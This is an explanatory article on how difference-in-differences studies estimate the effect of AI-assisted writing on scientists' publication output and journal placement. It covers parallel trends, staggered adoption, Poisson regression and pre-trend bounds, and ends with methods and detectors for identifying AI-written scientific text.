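# Difference-in-differences studies of AI-assisted writing and scientists' output, and what they show about research quality

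## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Scientists began to write papers with the help of large language models, AI systems that produce and revise text, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Economists and other researchers have since tried to measure how this help affects scientific output. They compare changes in the publication records of scientists whose papers show signs of AI-assisted writing (drafting, translating or editing the text with a language model) with changes in the records of similar scientists whose papers show no such signs. The result is a difference-in-differences estimate, which is one group's change over time minus the other's.

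Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025, revised October 2026) applied this method to social and behavioural scientists in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*. By 2025, apparent AI users' output had risen by 72% relative to comparable colleagues' output, while the average rank of the journals that accepted the AI users' work had risen by about 1%.

It is unclear what those two numbers imply about the quality of the research. One reassuring reading is that scientists are producing far more and the work is no worse. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch gave that reading in January 2026, when they wrote in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that AI users publish more "without any decline in quality". The first version of their paper, *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance*, had also reported gains in "publication quality". In the revised version, they instead refer to "journal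 placement" and warn that it captures the prestige of the outlets an author publishes in, not the intrinsic quality of the papers. The estimated change in journal rank is small in all the versions, but they have changed what they take it to measure.

### From project to journal

A research project starts with a question and usually goes through data collection, analysis and some coding before anyone writes it up. Many scientists then post the manuscript as a preprint, a public version on an online repository such as arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) or SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). Posting a preprint does not require peer review, in which specialists judge the work. Peer review happens after scientists submit the manuscript to a journal. An editor may reject it at once or send it to referees, who recommend rejection, revision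 or acceptance. Scientists often submit a rejected paper to a less selective journal, so it may still be published.

A count of preprints therefore measures something different from a count of journal articles. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted preprints and found that output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, among authors who seemed to have adopted language models. Filimonovic and colleagues object that this growth does not show how many of the extra manuscripts would pass peer review, so they counted peer-reviewed articles. Passing peer review is some evidence of quality, but it shows only that a paper met one journal's standard, and standards vary between journals.

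Peer review also delays publication. A scientist whose article appeared in 2023 may have finished a full draft before ChatGPT's release and used AI only for revision, if at all. A jump in a scientist's 2023 output is therefore a poor guide to how AI affected projects that began that year.

Scientists use AI for more than writing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages of 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Writing and communication alone accounted for 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* summary puts the share of scientists who used the system to develop research ideas at 68%. Some fields also rely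 on specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe general chatbots as helping with analysis, code and manuscripts, while specialised models supply predictions and data for a particular field.

The distinction matters because the field studies detect AI use from the wording of papers. They count scientists who use AI only for coding as non-users, since it doesn't change the wording of their abstracts. Scientists who write with AI may well code with it too, so some of their extra papers may be due to the help with coding.

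### The parts of research quality

People who grade research professionally judge quality on several criteria, and their lists overlap a good deal. Assessors in the UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national evaluation of university research, awarded one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality* (2024) gives the star definitions. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has asked its reviewers to apply four criteria, including technical soundness, clarity and originality, according to the instructions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Together, these lists cover soundness, novelty, importance and clarity.

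A paper is sound if its methods suit its question and its evidence supports its conclusions. *The Ethos of the PEERfect REVIEWer* (2026), a guide for referees, adds that the paper should discuss its limitations openly. A novel paper contributes something that earlier work did not. An important one changes what other people can do or ought to believe, which is often hard to see for years. Citations, the usual measure of importance, build up so slowly that Filimonovic and colleagues chose not to use them for papers from 2023 onward. A clear paper lets a competent reader follow the argument and, ideally, repeat the work.

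AI-assisted writing directly affects a paper's clarity, but its effect on soundness is mostly indirect. Better English doesn't fix a faulty statistical analysis. A scientist who saves a week on drafting might use it to check the analysis, or to write another paper. A language model can also insert errors that nobody catches.

Readers have also used clarity to judge the other parts of a paper's quality, because careful prose used to take effort and suggested a careful author. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that clarity is becoming a less reliable sign of quality now that a language model can produce polished text on any topic. If they are right, referees who rely on it will overrate some papers, and measures of quality that depend on referees will include some of that error.

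Novelty is the part of research quality that critics fear will decline. In comments reported by 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warned that scientists who ask AI for ideas may converge on the same popular topics. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a shift towards safer questions. Neither observation is conclusive, and both concern AI in research generally more than AI in writing. But a literature could become clearer and no less sound while becoming less original, and a single "quality" score would hide the loss of originality.

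### Projects, authors and the literature

AI may also raise or lower the quality of a single project, of the set of papers one author publishes in a year, or of the whole literature that other scientists have to search, read and build on. The effects at these three levels may differ.

Suppose a scientist has four projects under way and time to finish two of them. Suppose also that we could score each project's quality from 0 to 100, and that AI raises every score by two points and frees enough time to finish all four.

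| Project | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 62 |
| C | 50 (abandoned) | 52 |
| D | 40 (abandoned) | 42 |
| Average of the published papers | 65 | 57 |

Every project has improved, but the author's average has fallen by eight points, entirely because C and D, which used to go unpublished, are now included. We can't tell from the average whether the world is worse off. That depends on whether a paper that scores 42 is a small contribution or a waste of its readers' time.

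If AI improves each project by ten points instead of two, the four papers score 80, 70, 60 and 50, and their average is still 65. The average would also stay the same if AI improved nothing and the two extra projects were as good as the old ones. So even with a perfect measure of quality, the average can stay flat whether AI improves every project a lot or not at all. This is the main reason to be cautious about the 1% change in average journal rank, separate from any doubts about journal rank itself.

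Filimonovic and colleagues make the same point in economic terms. Scientists have a fixed amount of time, and AI reduces the time one activity takes. They could put all the saved time into additional projects, which would raise output but not necessarily average placement, or they could use it all to improve the same projects. Theory does not determine how scientists divide the time between these uses, and survey evidence has not shown it either. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research, which could mean more projects or better ones.

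The average quality of published papers can change even if each author's average stays the same. Suppose one scientist publishes a paper that scores 80 and another publishes one that scores 40, for an average of 60. If AI allows the weaker scientist to publish three papers at 40 while the stronger one still publishes one at 80, the average drops to 50, though neither author's own average has changed. If AI increases the stronger scientist's output more, the average rises instead. A study that tracks changes within authors will miss both shifts unless it also weights authors by how much they now publish. It will also miss newcomers. Filimonovic and colleagues could include only people who had published both before and after ChatGPT's release, so their estimates exclude scientists who first published in 2023 or later.

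The value of a literature depends on the range of topics it covers as well as the average quality of its papers. Hao and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Filimonovic and colleagues, studied AI as a research method and found that it raised individual scientists' output and citations but narrowed the range of topics across science. According to Physics World's account of research on this narrowing, AI tools appear to steer work towards fields already rich in data. This evidence does not concern AI writing help, but it shows that individual gains can occur alongside collective losses.

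### Field comparisons and benchmark scores

Field comparisons, like the study that opened this section, observe scientists at their ordinary work. The scientists decide for themselves whether to use AI, which projects to pursue and what to do with any time they save, and they send the results to real referees. The outcome is their publication record, which is more reliable than their own impressions of their productivity. Respondents in OpenAI's study estimated that AI let them complete research tasks almost twice as fast. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville replied that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. But researchers who run field comparisons don't control who uses AI. They must infer it from the text, and scientists who take it up may differ from those who don't in ways that affect how much they publish. Kusumegi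 and colleagues concede that a causal reading of their estimates "requires assumptions that are difficult to satisfy". Publication records also lag behind changes in AI. The data from Kusumegi and colleagues end in mid-2024, before much stronger models arrived.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks test an AI system with no scientist involved. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% in July 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator knows exactly which model did the work, can give every model the same problems, and can publish a score within days of a release, while a field study takes years. But the evaluator does not observe a scientist deciding which problem deserves a month's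 work, misreading an answer, or using spare time to start another paper. A field study tries to estimate what happened after people started using the tool.

Records of how scientists use chatbots fall between the two kinds of evidence. *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, which show researchers' real work but not the papers that may have resulted from it.

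### What a "yes" would require

Do field comparisons reveal anything about research quality that benchmark scores miss? A study would have to meet all three conditions to show that they do.

A difference-in-differences study needs a comparison group that shows, at least approximately, what the AI users would have done without AI. If the scientists who took up AI were already heading for a productive few years, with several projects close to completion, the estimated effect of AI will include papers they would have published anyway. Estimates of quality have the same problem, because an author already on the way to better journals would have reached some of them without AI.

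A study of research quality needs a valid measure, one that responds when papers become more or less sound, novel, important or clear, and doesn't respond much to anything else. Researchers must also specify which of these qualities they are measuring and whether the study describes projects, authors or the literature. For example, an author's average journal rank might be a reasonable measure of career success but barely change when statistical errors become more common.

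The case for a "yes" also needs a finding that benchmark scores could not have supplied. The fact that language models write fluent abstracts would not qualify, because an evaluator can establish it without studying any scientists. How scientists divide their saved time between more papers and better ones would qualify, because it depends on their incentives and judgement as much as on the model. The 72% rise in output clearly meets this condition, since no test of a model alone could have produced it, but it measures quantity. The corresponding figure for quality is the 1% change in average journal rank, so the case for a "yes" depends on how much that figure can show about research quality.

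## How difference-in-differences estimates an effect

The 72% rise in output and the 1% rise in journal rank come from the same kind of calculation, which in its simplest form uses only four averages. As an invented example, suppose scientists who write with AI averaged four papers a year before ChatGPT's release and six afterwards, while a comparison group who don't write with AI went from two to three.

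| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Comparison group | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Gap between the groups | 2 | 3 | **+1** |

If we looked only at the later period, AI users would seem to have a three-paper advantage, but they were two papers ahead before anyone had ChatGPT. If we looked only at the users, they would seem to have gained two papers, but other scientists gained one without AI, perhaps because journals were clearing a backlog. Difference-in-differences removes both the old gap and the general rise:

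Estimate = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before) = (6 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 1 paper a year

The same subtraction gives an estimate of how many papers the users would have published without AI, which nobody can observe. They started at four papers, and adding the comparison group's gain of one gives an estimate of five. They actually published six, so the estimated effect of AI is one paper.

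### The effect on adopters

The estimate concerns only the people who took up AI. Each of them has two possible outputs in the later period: Y(1), the number of papers they publish with AI, and Y(0), the number they would have published without it. The average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, is the average difference between the two among adopters:

ATT = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among AI users

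The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) may be a poor guide to what would happen if scientists who don't use AI adopted it. Scientists who find it hard to write in English have a lot to gain from a language model and may have started using one early. If so, the others would gain less than the ATT suggests.

The average also depends on how much weight each person gets. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for applied researchers, illustrates this with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme that many states expanded in 2014. With every county weighted equally, the estimate is that expansion raised adult deaths that year by 0.1 per 100,000, but weighting counties by adult population changes the estimate to a fall of 2.6 per 100,000. Both estimates are valid, but the first describes the average county and the second the average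 adult. In a study of scientists, equal weights describe the average author, but someone interested in the whole literature might prefer to give prolific authors more weight.

### What has to be true

The calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without AI the users' average output would have changed by as much as the comparison group's did:

Average change in Y(0) among users = average change in Y(0) among the comparison group

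In the example, the users would have gained one paper anyway. The groups can start at different levels because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them.

Random assignment would make parallel trends hold on average, but scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI. Baker and colleagues explain that the reasons for that choice matter. If scientists adopt AI because of lasting traits, such as ambition or a large laboratory, those traits cancel out as long as they add the same number of papers every year. Temporary circumstances are more likely to bias the estimate. For example, a scientist who usually publishes four papers a year might publish only two in a bad year, then start using ChatGPT to catch up. They would probably have returned to four papers anyway, but the estimated effect of AI would include their recovery.

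A second assumption, no anticipation, is that adoption has no effect on output before the adoption date. Few scientists could have planned around ChatGPT before November 2022, but the assumption can also fail if a study dates adoption too late. If a scientist began using AI in 2023 and a study dates the change to 2024, the "before" figure already includes some of AI's effect, and the estimate will usually be too small.

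The calculation also assumes that one person's adoption doesn't affect anyone else's output. This is doubtful in publishing, where journals have limited space and referees. Suppose the comparison group would have reached 3.5 papers if nobody had used AI, but lost half a paper because AI users' manuscripts took some of their places in journals. The users would then have reached 5.5 papers without AI, so their true gain is half a paper. The estimate is still one paper, because it counts the comparison group's loss as part of the users' gain. Co-authorship can cause the opposite error. A non-user whose co-author writes faster with AI also publishes more, which raises the comparison group's output and makes the effect look smaller.

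### Papers or percentages

Another problem with the example is that the estimate depends on how we measure change. AI users went from four papers a year to six, and the comparison group went from two to three, so both increased by 50%. The estimated effect is one extra paper a year if we compare changes in the number of papers, but 0% if we compare percentage changes.

Each answer relies on a different version of parallel trends. In levels, we assume that without AI, users would have added one paper and reached five. In ratios, we assume that their output would have grown by half to six, the number they actually reached. The four averages can't show which assumption is right, so a researcher needs some reason to think that output grows by a similar number of papers, or by a similar percentage, across scientists with different starting outputs. I think percentages are more plausible for publication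 counts, since a group that produces twice as many papers probably has more people and projects to expand.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when parallel trends holds on every scale. It does if adoption is as good as random, or if the whole distribution of outcomes without treatment stays the same over time. It also does if adoption is effectively random for one part of the population and the distribution of untreated outcomes is stable for the rest. These conditions are hard to meet because scientists don't adopt AI at random and publication rates change from year to year.

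Roth and Sant'Anna also devised a test that can sometimes rule these conditions out. Suppose 10% of AI users published nothing in the earlier period, while the share of the comparison group who published nothing fell from 40% to 25%. If parallel trends held on every scale, the users' share would also have fallen by 15 points without AI, to −5%, which is impossible. In US wage data, Roth and Sant'Anna found impossible shares like this when they compared 2007 with 2015, and the test rejected the conditions. It did not reject them for 2010 to 2015, but that doesn't prove that the scale is unimportant.

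A simpler way to avoid the conflict in the example is to compare groups that start at the same average. If both groups averaged four papers before ChatGPT and the comparison group then averaged five, the users' predicted average would be five whether the change is measured as a difference or as a ratio. This is one advantage of matching each AI user with a non-user who had a similar publication record.

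### Counts with zeros

Researchers who want a percentage effect often use the logarithm of a scientist's paper count, because equal changes in the logarithm correspond to equal percentage changes in the count. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and many scientists publish nothing in a given year. Dropping those years would leave out scientists who went from publishing nothing to publishing something with AI's help.

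Poisson regression, a method for outcomes such as counts, avoids the problem by modelling the average count:

Expected papers = exp(person effect + year effect + β × AI use)

Here "exp" is the exponential function, which reverses the natural logarithm, and AI use is 1 after a scientist adopts AI and 0 otherwise. Each person has their own baseline, each year raises or lowers everyone's output by the same proportion, and AI use multiplies expected output by exp(β). In the opening example, exp(β) = (6 ÷ 4) ÷ (3 ÷ 2) = 1, so β is 0. The formula for the average has to be right, including its assumption of parallel trends in ratios, but the counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution.

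The percentage change is 100 × (exp(β) − 1), where β is the coefficient. A 72% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.54, so reading the coefficient as 54% would understate the effect by 18 percentage points. The difference hardly matters for small effects, since a β of 0.01 is an increase of 1.005%.

Many researchers instead add one to every count and take the logarithm, so that a count of zero becomes log(1), which is zero. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show that the result is not a percentage effect, because it depends on the units. Suppose AI raises one scientist's output from zero papers to one and leaves another's at four. The average change in log(Y + 1) is 0.35. Now suppose every paper has five authors and we give each author a fifth of the credit. The scientists' work is the same, but the average change falls to 0.09. A Poisson regression would estimate the rise in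 average output, which is 25% under either way of counting.

The units matter because no percentage describes a change from zero to one. Any method that averages individual effects has to assign that change a value, and with log(Y + 1) the value depends on the units. Changing the units alters the estimate more when the treatment has a larger effect on the share of people with a non-zero outcome. Chen and Roth checked this in ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation. In five, multiplying the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100%.

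Chen and Roth also prove that no other transformation can fix the problem. When outcomes can be zero, no measure can simultaneously be an average of individual effects, be independent of units and be calculated without further assumptions. Poisson regression estimates the percentage change in average output rather than the average of individual percentage changes. If AI takes one scientist from one paper to two and leaves another at nine, the individual changes are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, but average output rises by only 10%. A Poisson estimate therefore depends heavily on prolific authors. For yearly publication counts, Chen and Roth consider it reasonable to treat a move from zero papers to one much like a move from one to two, since a zero may only reflect the timing of publication.

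### Event studies

With several years of data, researchers can estimate a separate effect for each year, which is called an event study. They usually take the last year before adoption as the baseline and ask how much the gap between the groups has changed since then. Here is a longer version of the opening example:

| Year | AI users | Comparison group | Gap | Change in gap since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
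| 2020 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 2022 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | baseline |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are estimated effects of AI. Because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2020 and 2021, the figures for those years, known as pre-trends, show how much the gap between the groups changed for other reasons. The 2024 estimate needs a stronger assumption than the 2023 estimate, since it is correct only if the groups would have moved in parallel for two years without AI, instead of one.

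The choice of baseline can also change the overall result. The average of the two later estimates is 0.7 papers. A regression with one coefficient for all the years after release gives 0.8, because it compares those years with the average of all three earlier years, including 2021, when the gap was unusually small. The difference can be much larger in practice. In the Medicaid data, Baker and colleagues get an average effect of −0.70 deaths per 100,000 with the 2013 baseline and −2.53 with the single coefficient.

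### When people adopt at different times

The explanation so far assumes that everyone adopts AI at the same time. Filimonovic and colleagues use a common adoption date, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues use dates that differ between authors, which economists call staggered adoption. For years, economists analysed staggered adoption with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each person and each year its own constant and then estimates one coefficient for the treatment. With two groups and two periods, this coefficient equals the result of the four-average calculation, but with staggered dates it can be a badly wrong estimate of the effect.

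Suppose every scientist would publish four papers a year without AI. Early adopters use AI in both years. It adds one paper in year 1 and three in year 2, because by then they have learned to use it better. Late adopters start in year 2 and gain one paper.

| Papers per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Late adopters | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Never adopt | 4 | 4 | 0 |

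If the early adopters serve as the comparison group for the late ones, the estimate is 1 − 2 = −1. AI appears to cost the late adopters a paper a year, although it helped everyone who used it. The early adopters' growing benefit has entered the calculation as if it were the ordinary trend. In general, when parallel trends holds, this comparison gives

Late group's effect − growth in the early group's effect = 1 − (3 − 1) = −1

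The people who never adopt are a sound comparison group, and comparing against them gives the correct estimate of +1. The regression averages the two comparisons, with weights that depend on the sizes of the groups. The coefficient is 0 if there are as many early adopters as people who never adopt, and −0.5 if there are three times as many early adopters. The problem may therefore get worse as AI spreads and fewer scientists have never used it.

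In *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, Goodman-Bacon (2021) proved that the regression coefficient is a weighted average of two-group, two-period comparisons like these. Some are between adopters and people who never adopt, some are between early adopters and later ones who haven't started yet, and some are between late adopters and people who have already started. Larger groups get more weight, and so do groups that adopt near the middle of the study period. The weights are all positive, but the comparisons with people who have already adopted subtract some of the true effects.

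Effects that stay constant after adoption do not bias the estimate. If the early adopters had gained one paper in both years, their output would not have changed between years 1 and 2, so the comparison would have given the correct +1. But there is little reason to expect a constant effect from AI, because models improve every few months and people get better at using them. Growing effects make the estimate too low. If the early adopters' benefit had instead faded from three papers to one, the estimate for the late adopters would have been too high, at +3.

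In their review of this research, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) call comparisons with earlier adopters "forbidden". Econometricians have developed several estimators that avoid these comparisons. The estimators differ mainly in whom they compare adopters with instead.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method measures the change in output for each cohort, meaning the people who adopted in the same year, since the year before adoption. The researcher subtracts the change over the same years among people who never adopt or, optionally, among everyone who hasn't adopted yet, then averages the results across cohorts. In *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, the guide to their software, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025) recommend both comparison groups and warn against using people who have already adopted.

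Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham keep the regression but give every cohort its own coefficient for each year before and after adoption. Baker and colleagues point out that this produces the same estimates as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method when the comparison group is people who never adopt.

Imputation works in two steps. The researcher first estimates the person and year effects using only data from people who never adopt AI and from adopters' years before adoption. The researcher then uses these effects to predict what each adopter would have published without AI, and subtracts that prediction from what the adopter actually published. *Two-Stage Differences in Differences* (Gardner, Thakral and colleagues, 2024) sets out one version, and Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess developed another.

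In stacking, the researcher builds a small dataset for each cohort, with the adopters and a comparison group who stay untreated throughout a fixed window, such as the three years after the cohort adopts. The researcher then combines the datasets and analyses them together. The comparison group stays the same throughout a cohort's window, so changes in its membership can't be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues used this approach to study the minimum wage.

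All these methods can give misleading results if the comparison group is a bad one. Scientists who still don't use AI after several years may be unusual in ways that affect how much they publish, such as being close to retirement. Scientists who are about to adopt AI may resemble current users more closely, but if a bad year leads them to adopt it, their recent output is a poor guide to how users' output would have changed without AI. Imputation uses more of the data and can be more precise, but it requires parallel trends in the years before adoption as well as after. Baker and colleagues prefer a comparison group that hasn't adopted yet for their Medicaid example, and advise researchers to state which version of parallel trends they are assuming.

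### What pre-trends can show

Most event-study papers include a chart of the pre-trends, which is worth checking because a large pre-trend is a warning. But estimates close to zero before adoption don't establish parallel trends, because the assumption is about what would have happened after adoption without AI. If scientists who took up ChatGPT also worked in fields whose funding grew from 2023, their output would have risen even without AI, and the data from earlier years wouldn't show it.

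A test may also miss a trend that was already there. In the Medicaid event study, none of the estimates before expansion is statistically distinguishable from zero, which researchers often take as support for parallel trends. But those estimates average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger in size than all but one of the estimated effects after expansion. The data are too noisy to show whether the trends were parallel.

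Jonathan Roth warned in 2022 that relying on such a test can make bias worse, as Baker and colleagues note. Suppose AI has no effect, but the gap between AI users and other scientists is growing by 0.2 papers a year for other reasons, from 1.8 in 2021 to 2.0 in 2022 and 2.2 in 2023. A typical study would wrongly estimate an effect of 0.2 papers. Now suppose one sample happens to show a gap of only 1.8 in 2022. The pre-trend looks flat, so the study passes the test, but the estimated effect for 2023 doubles to 0.4. Both the pre-trend and the effect are measured against the 2022 gap, so the same chance error hides the trend and inflates the estimate. If researchers publish only the studies that pass, the published estimates can be more biased than the estimates from all the studies.

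### Putting bounds on the error

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed in 2023 that researchers should ask how wrong parallel trends would have to be to change the conclusion. In the most common version of their method, a researcher finds the largest year-to-year change in the gap before adoption, then assumes that without the treatment, the gap would have changed each year after adoption by no more than M̄ ("M-bar") times that amount. Setting M̄ to 0 assumes that parallel trends holds exactly, while setting it to 1 allows yearly changes as large as the largest one before adoption.

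In the event-study example, the largest change before ChatGPT's release was 0.3 papers. The allowed error is therefore 0.3 × M̄ papers in 2023 and twice that in 2024, because errors can accumulate.

| M̄ | Possible effect in 2023 | Possible effect in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

The 2024 effect stays positive until M̄ reaches about 1.7, which researchers call the breakdown value. No standard figure counts as safe, so a reader has to judge whether the years after ChatGPT's release were likely to be more turbulent than the years before it.

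The table leaves out sampling error, which can widen the ranges considerably. For Medicaid's effect in 2014, Baker and colleagues start from −2.6 deaths per 100,000 and allow for an error of about 4 in either direction, the size of the largest earlier change. This gives a range of −6.6 to 1.4. Accounting for sampling error widens it to −11.1 to 5.1, which is too wide to be of much use.

Breakdown values in real studies can be low. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google's AI search and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. An error less than a third as large as the worst one before the change would make the effect on daily comments statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

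A high breakdown value isn't conclusive either. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes an estimated effect of 6.7 log points, or roughly 7%, that held even when allowing for errors larger than the whole visible pre-trend. But that pre-trend was an average over several cohorts, some of which had steep trends of their own. Without those cohorts, the estimate was close to zero. Rambachan and Roth's other main approach, which limits how sharply the trend in the gap can bend from one period to the next, gave a range too wide to be conclusive.

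*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) identifies a weakness that is particularly relevant to scientists' output. Suppose both groups' output grew by exactly 0.2 papers a year before ChatGPT. In 2023 the AI users gain another 0.2, while the comparison group's output drops by 0.5. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7 papers, assuming the users' output would also have dropped by 0.5 without AI. If the users would instead have continued on their own earlier path, the effect is zero. Because the pre-trends are parallel, the largest earlier error is zero, and the bounds stay at 0.7 however large M̄ is. The only warning sign is the fall in the comparison group's output, which a chart of the gap alone would hide, so it helps to check each group's average output as well as the difference between them.

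## Deciding which scientists used AI to write

The methods described so far assume that the researcher knows who adopted AI, which is rarely true in studies of scientific output. AI companies hold the records of who used their chatbots, and few scientists mention using them in their papers. Researchers therefore infer AI use from the wording of papers, or rely on what scientists declare or report in surveys, and each of these sources misses some users.

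### Marker words

Language models overuse certain words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) compared the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts before and after ChatGPT's release. Its list of 379 marker words includes "delves" but also ordinary words such as "potential" and "these".

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used this list to estimate how many papers had AI help. For example, if the word "these" had followed its 2018–2022 trend, it would have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025. It appeared in 50%, so at least 17% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The true share is higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Out of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word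 without AI, and 17 of those gained it, so the share is at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%.

In general, if q is the observed share of papers with the word, h the share expected from human writers, m the share among AI-assisted papers and β the proportion of papers that are AI-assisted, then

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m, so β = (q − h) ÷ (m − h) ≥ (q − h) ÷ (1 − h)

Nobody can observe m, but it can't exceed 1, which gives the minimum on the right. Holzwarth and colleagues then look for papers that contain at least one word from a large set. Almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulated data, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true share.

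But the simulation assumed that human word use was known. With real papers, the researcher has to forecast it three years past the last data from before ChatGPT, and a small error in the forecast can shift the estimate by several percentage points. For one set of words, 83% of biomedical papers contained at least one in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, which implies that AI helped with 68% of papers. If people's own use of these words had risen to 87%, perhaps because they picked up the style from AI, the estimate would fall to about 62%. Writers may also avoid words that have become known as signs of AI. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and found that some became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading.

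The 83% figure also shows why this method can't identify individual users. A word that most papers contained before ChatGPT can help measure a change across a million papers, but finding it in any one paper is almost no evidence that AI was used. The method also can't distinguish a light AI edit from a full AI draft.

### Mixture models

Another approach compares word frequencies in text written by people and text written by a language model. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, counted words in papers from 2020 and in text that a language model had produced for the study. They then found the mixture of the two that best reproduced the word frequencies in each later month's papers. This gave an estimate of the share of sentences that a model had substantially altered, beyond basic corrections to spelling and grammar.

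Liang and colleagues tested the method by adding known amounts of AI text to papers from before ChatGPT, and the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. The estimates for November 2022, when the true share should have been about zero, were between 2.4% and 3.4%. By September 2024, the estimate had reached 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts.

Estimates from mixture models depend on how researchers prompt the AI to produce sample text. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that applied mixture models to computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated that AI had affected 35% of the text, and the other 18%. Like marker words, mixture models estimate AI use across a body of text rather than in particular papers.

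### Detectors for individual papers

To sort scientists into AI users and non-users, a researcher has to decide whether each paper was written with AI. A detector gives every text a score, and the researcher counts texts above a chosen threshold as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text.

The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and AI imitations of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. RoBERTa, an open-source detector, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. The test covered news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, but no scientific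 papers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on several kinds of text, including scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 165 human scientific passages, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of zero to about 2%. All three caught nearly all the AI text written from a simple prompt. But when a model was given five samples of a scientist's writing to imitate, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of its scientific passages.

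Scientists often use AI to edit drafts they wrote themselves, and detectors are much worse at spotting this than at spotting text written entirely by AI. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that the best of six detectors caught 26% of passages in which AI had polished half the sentences, and 6% of those in which it had polished a tenth. These rates are for a strict threshold that allows one false alarm per thousand human texts, and a looser threshold catches more. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the best detector distinguished human text from AI-edited text with 93% accuracy, but another classifier was only 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

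Human editing can also skew detectors' results. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores, and others gave them lower ones. A scientist who pays a copy-editor might therefore count as an AI user in one study and a non-user in another.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, built a detector for AI-edited abstracts. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier was more accurate than GPTZero and another commercial tool, both of which missed many polished abstracts. It also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, almost certainly in error. The rate depended on the repository and the authors' countries.

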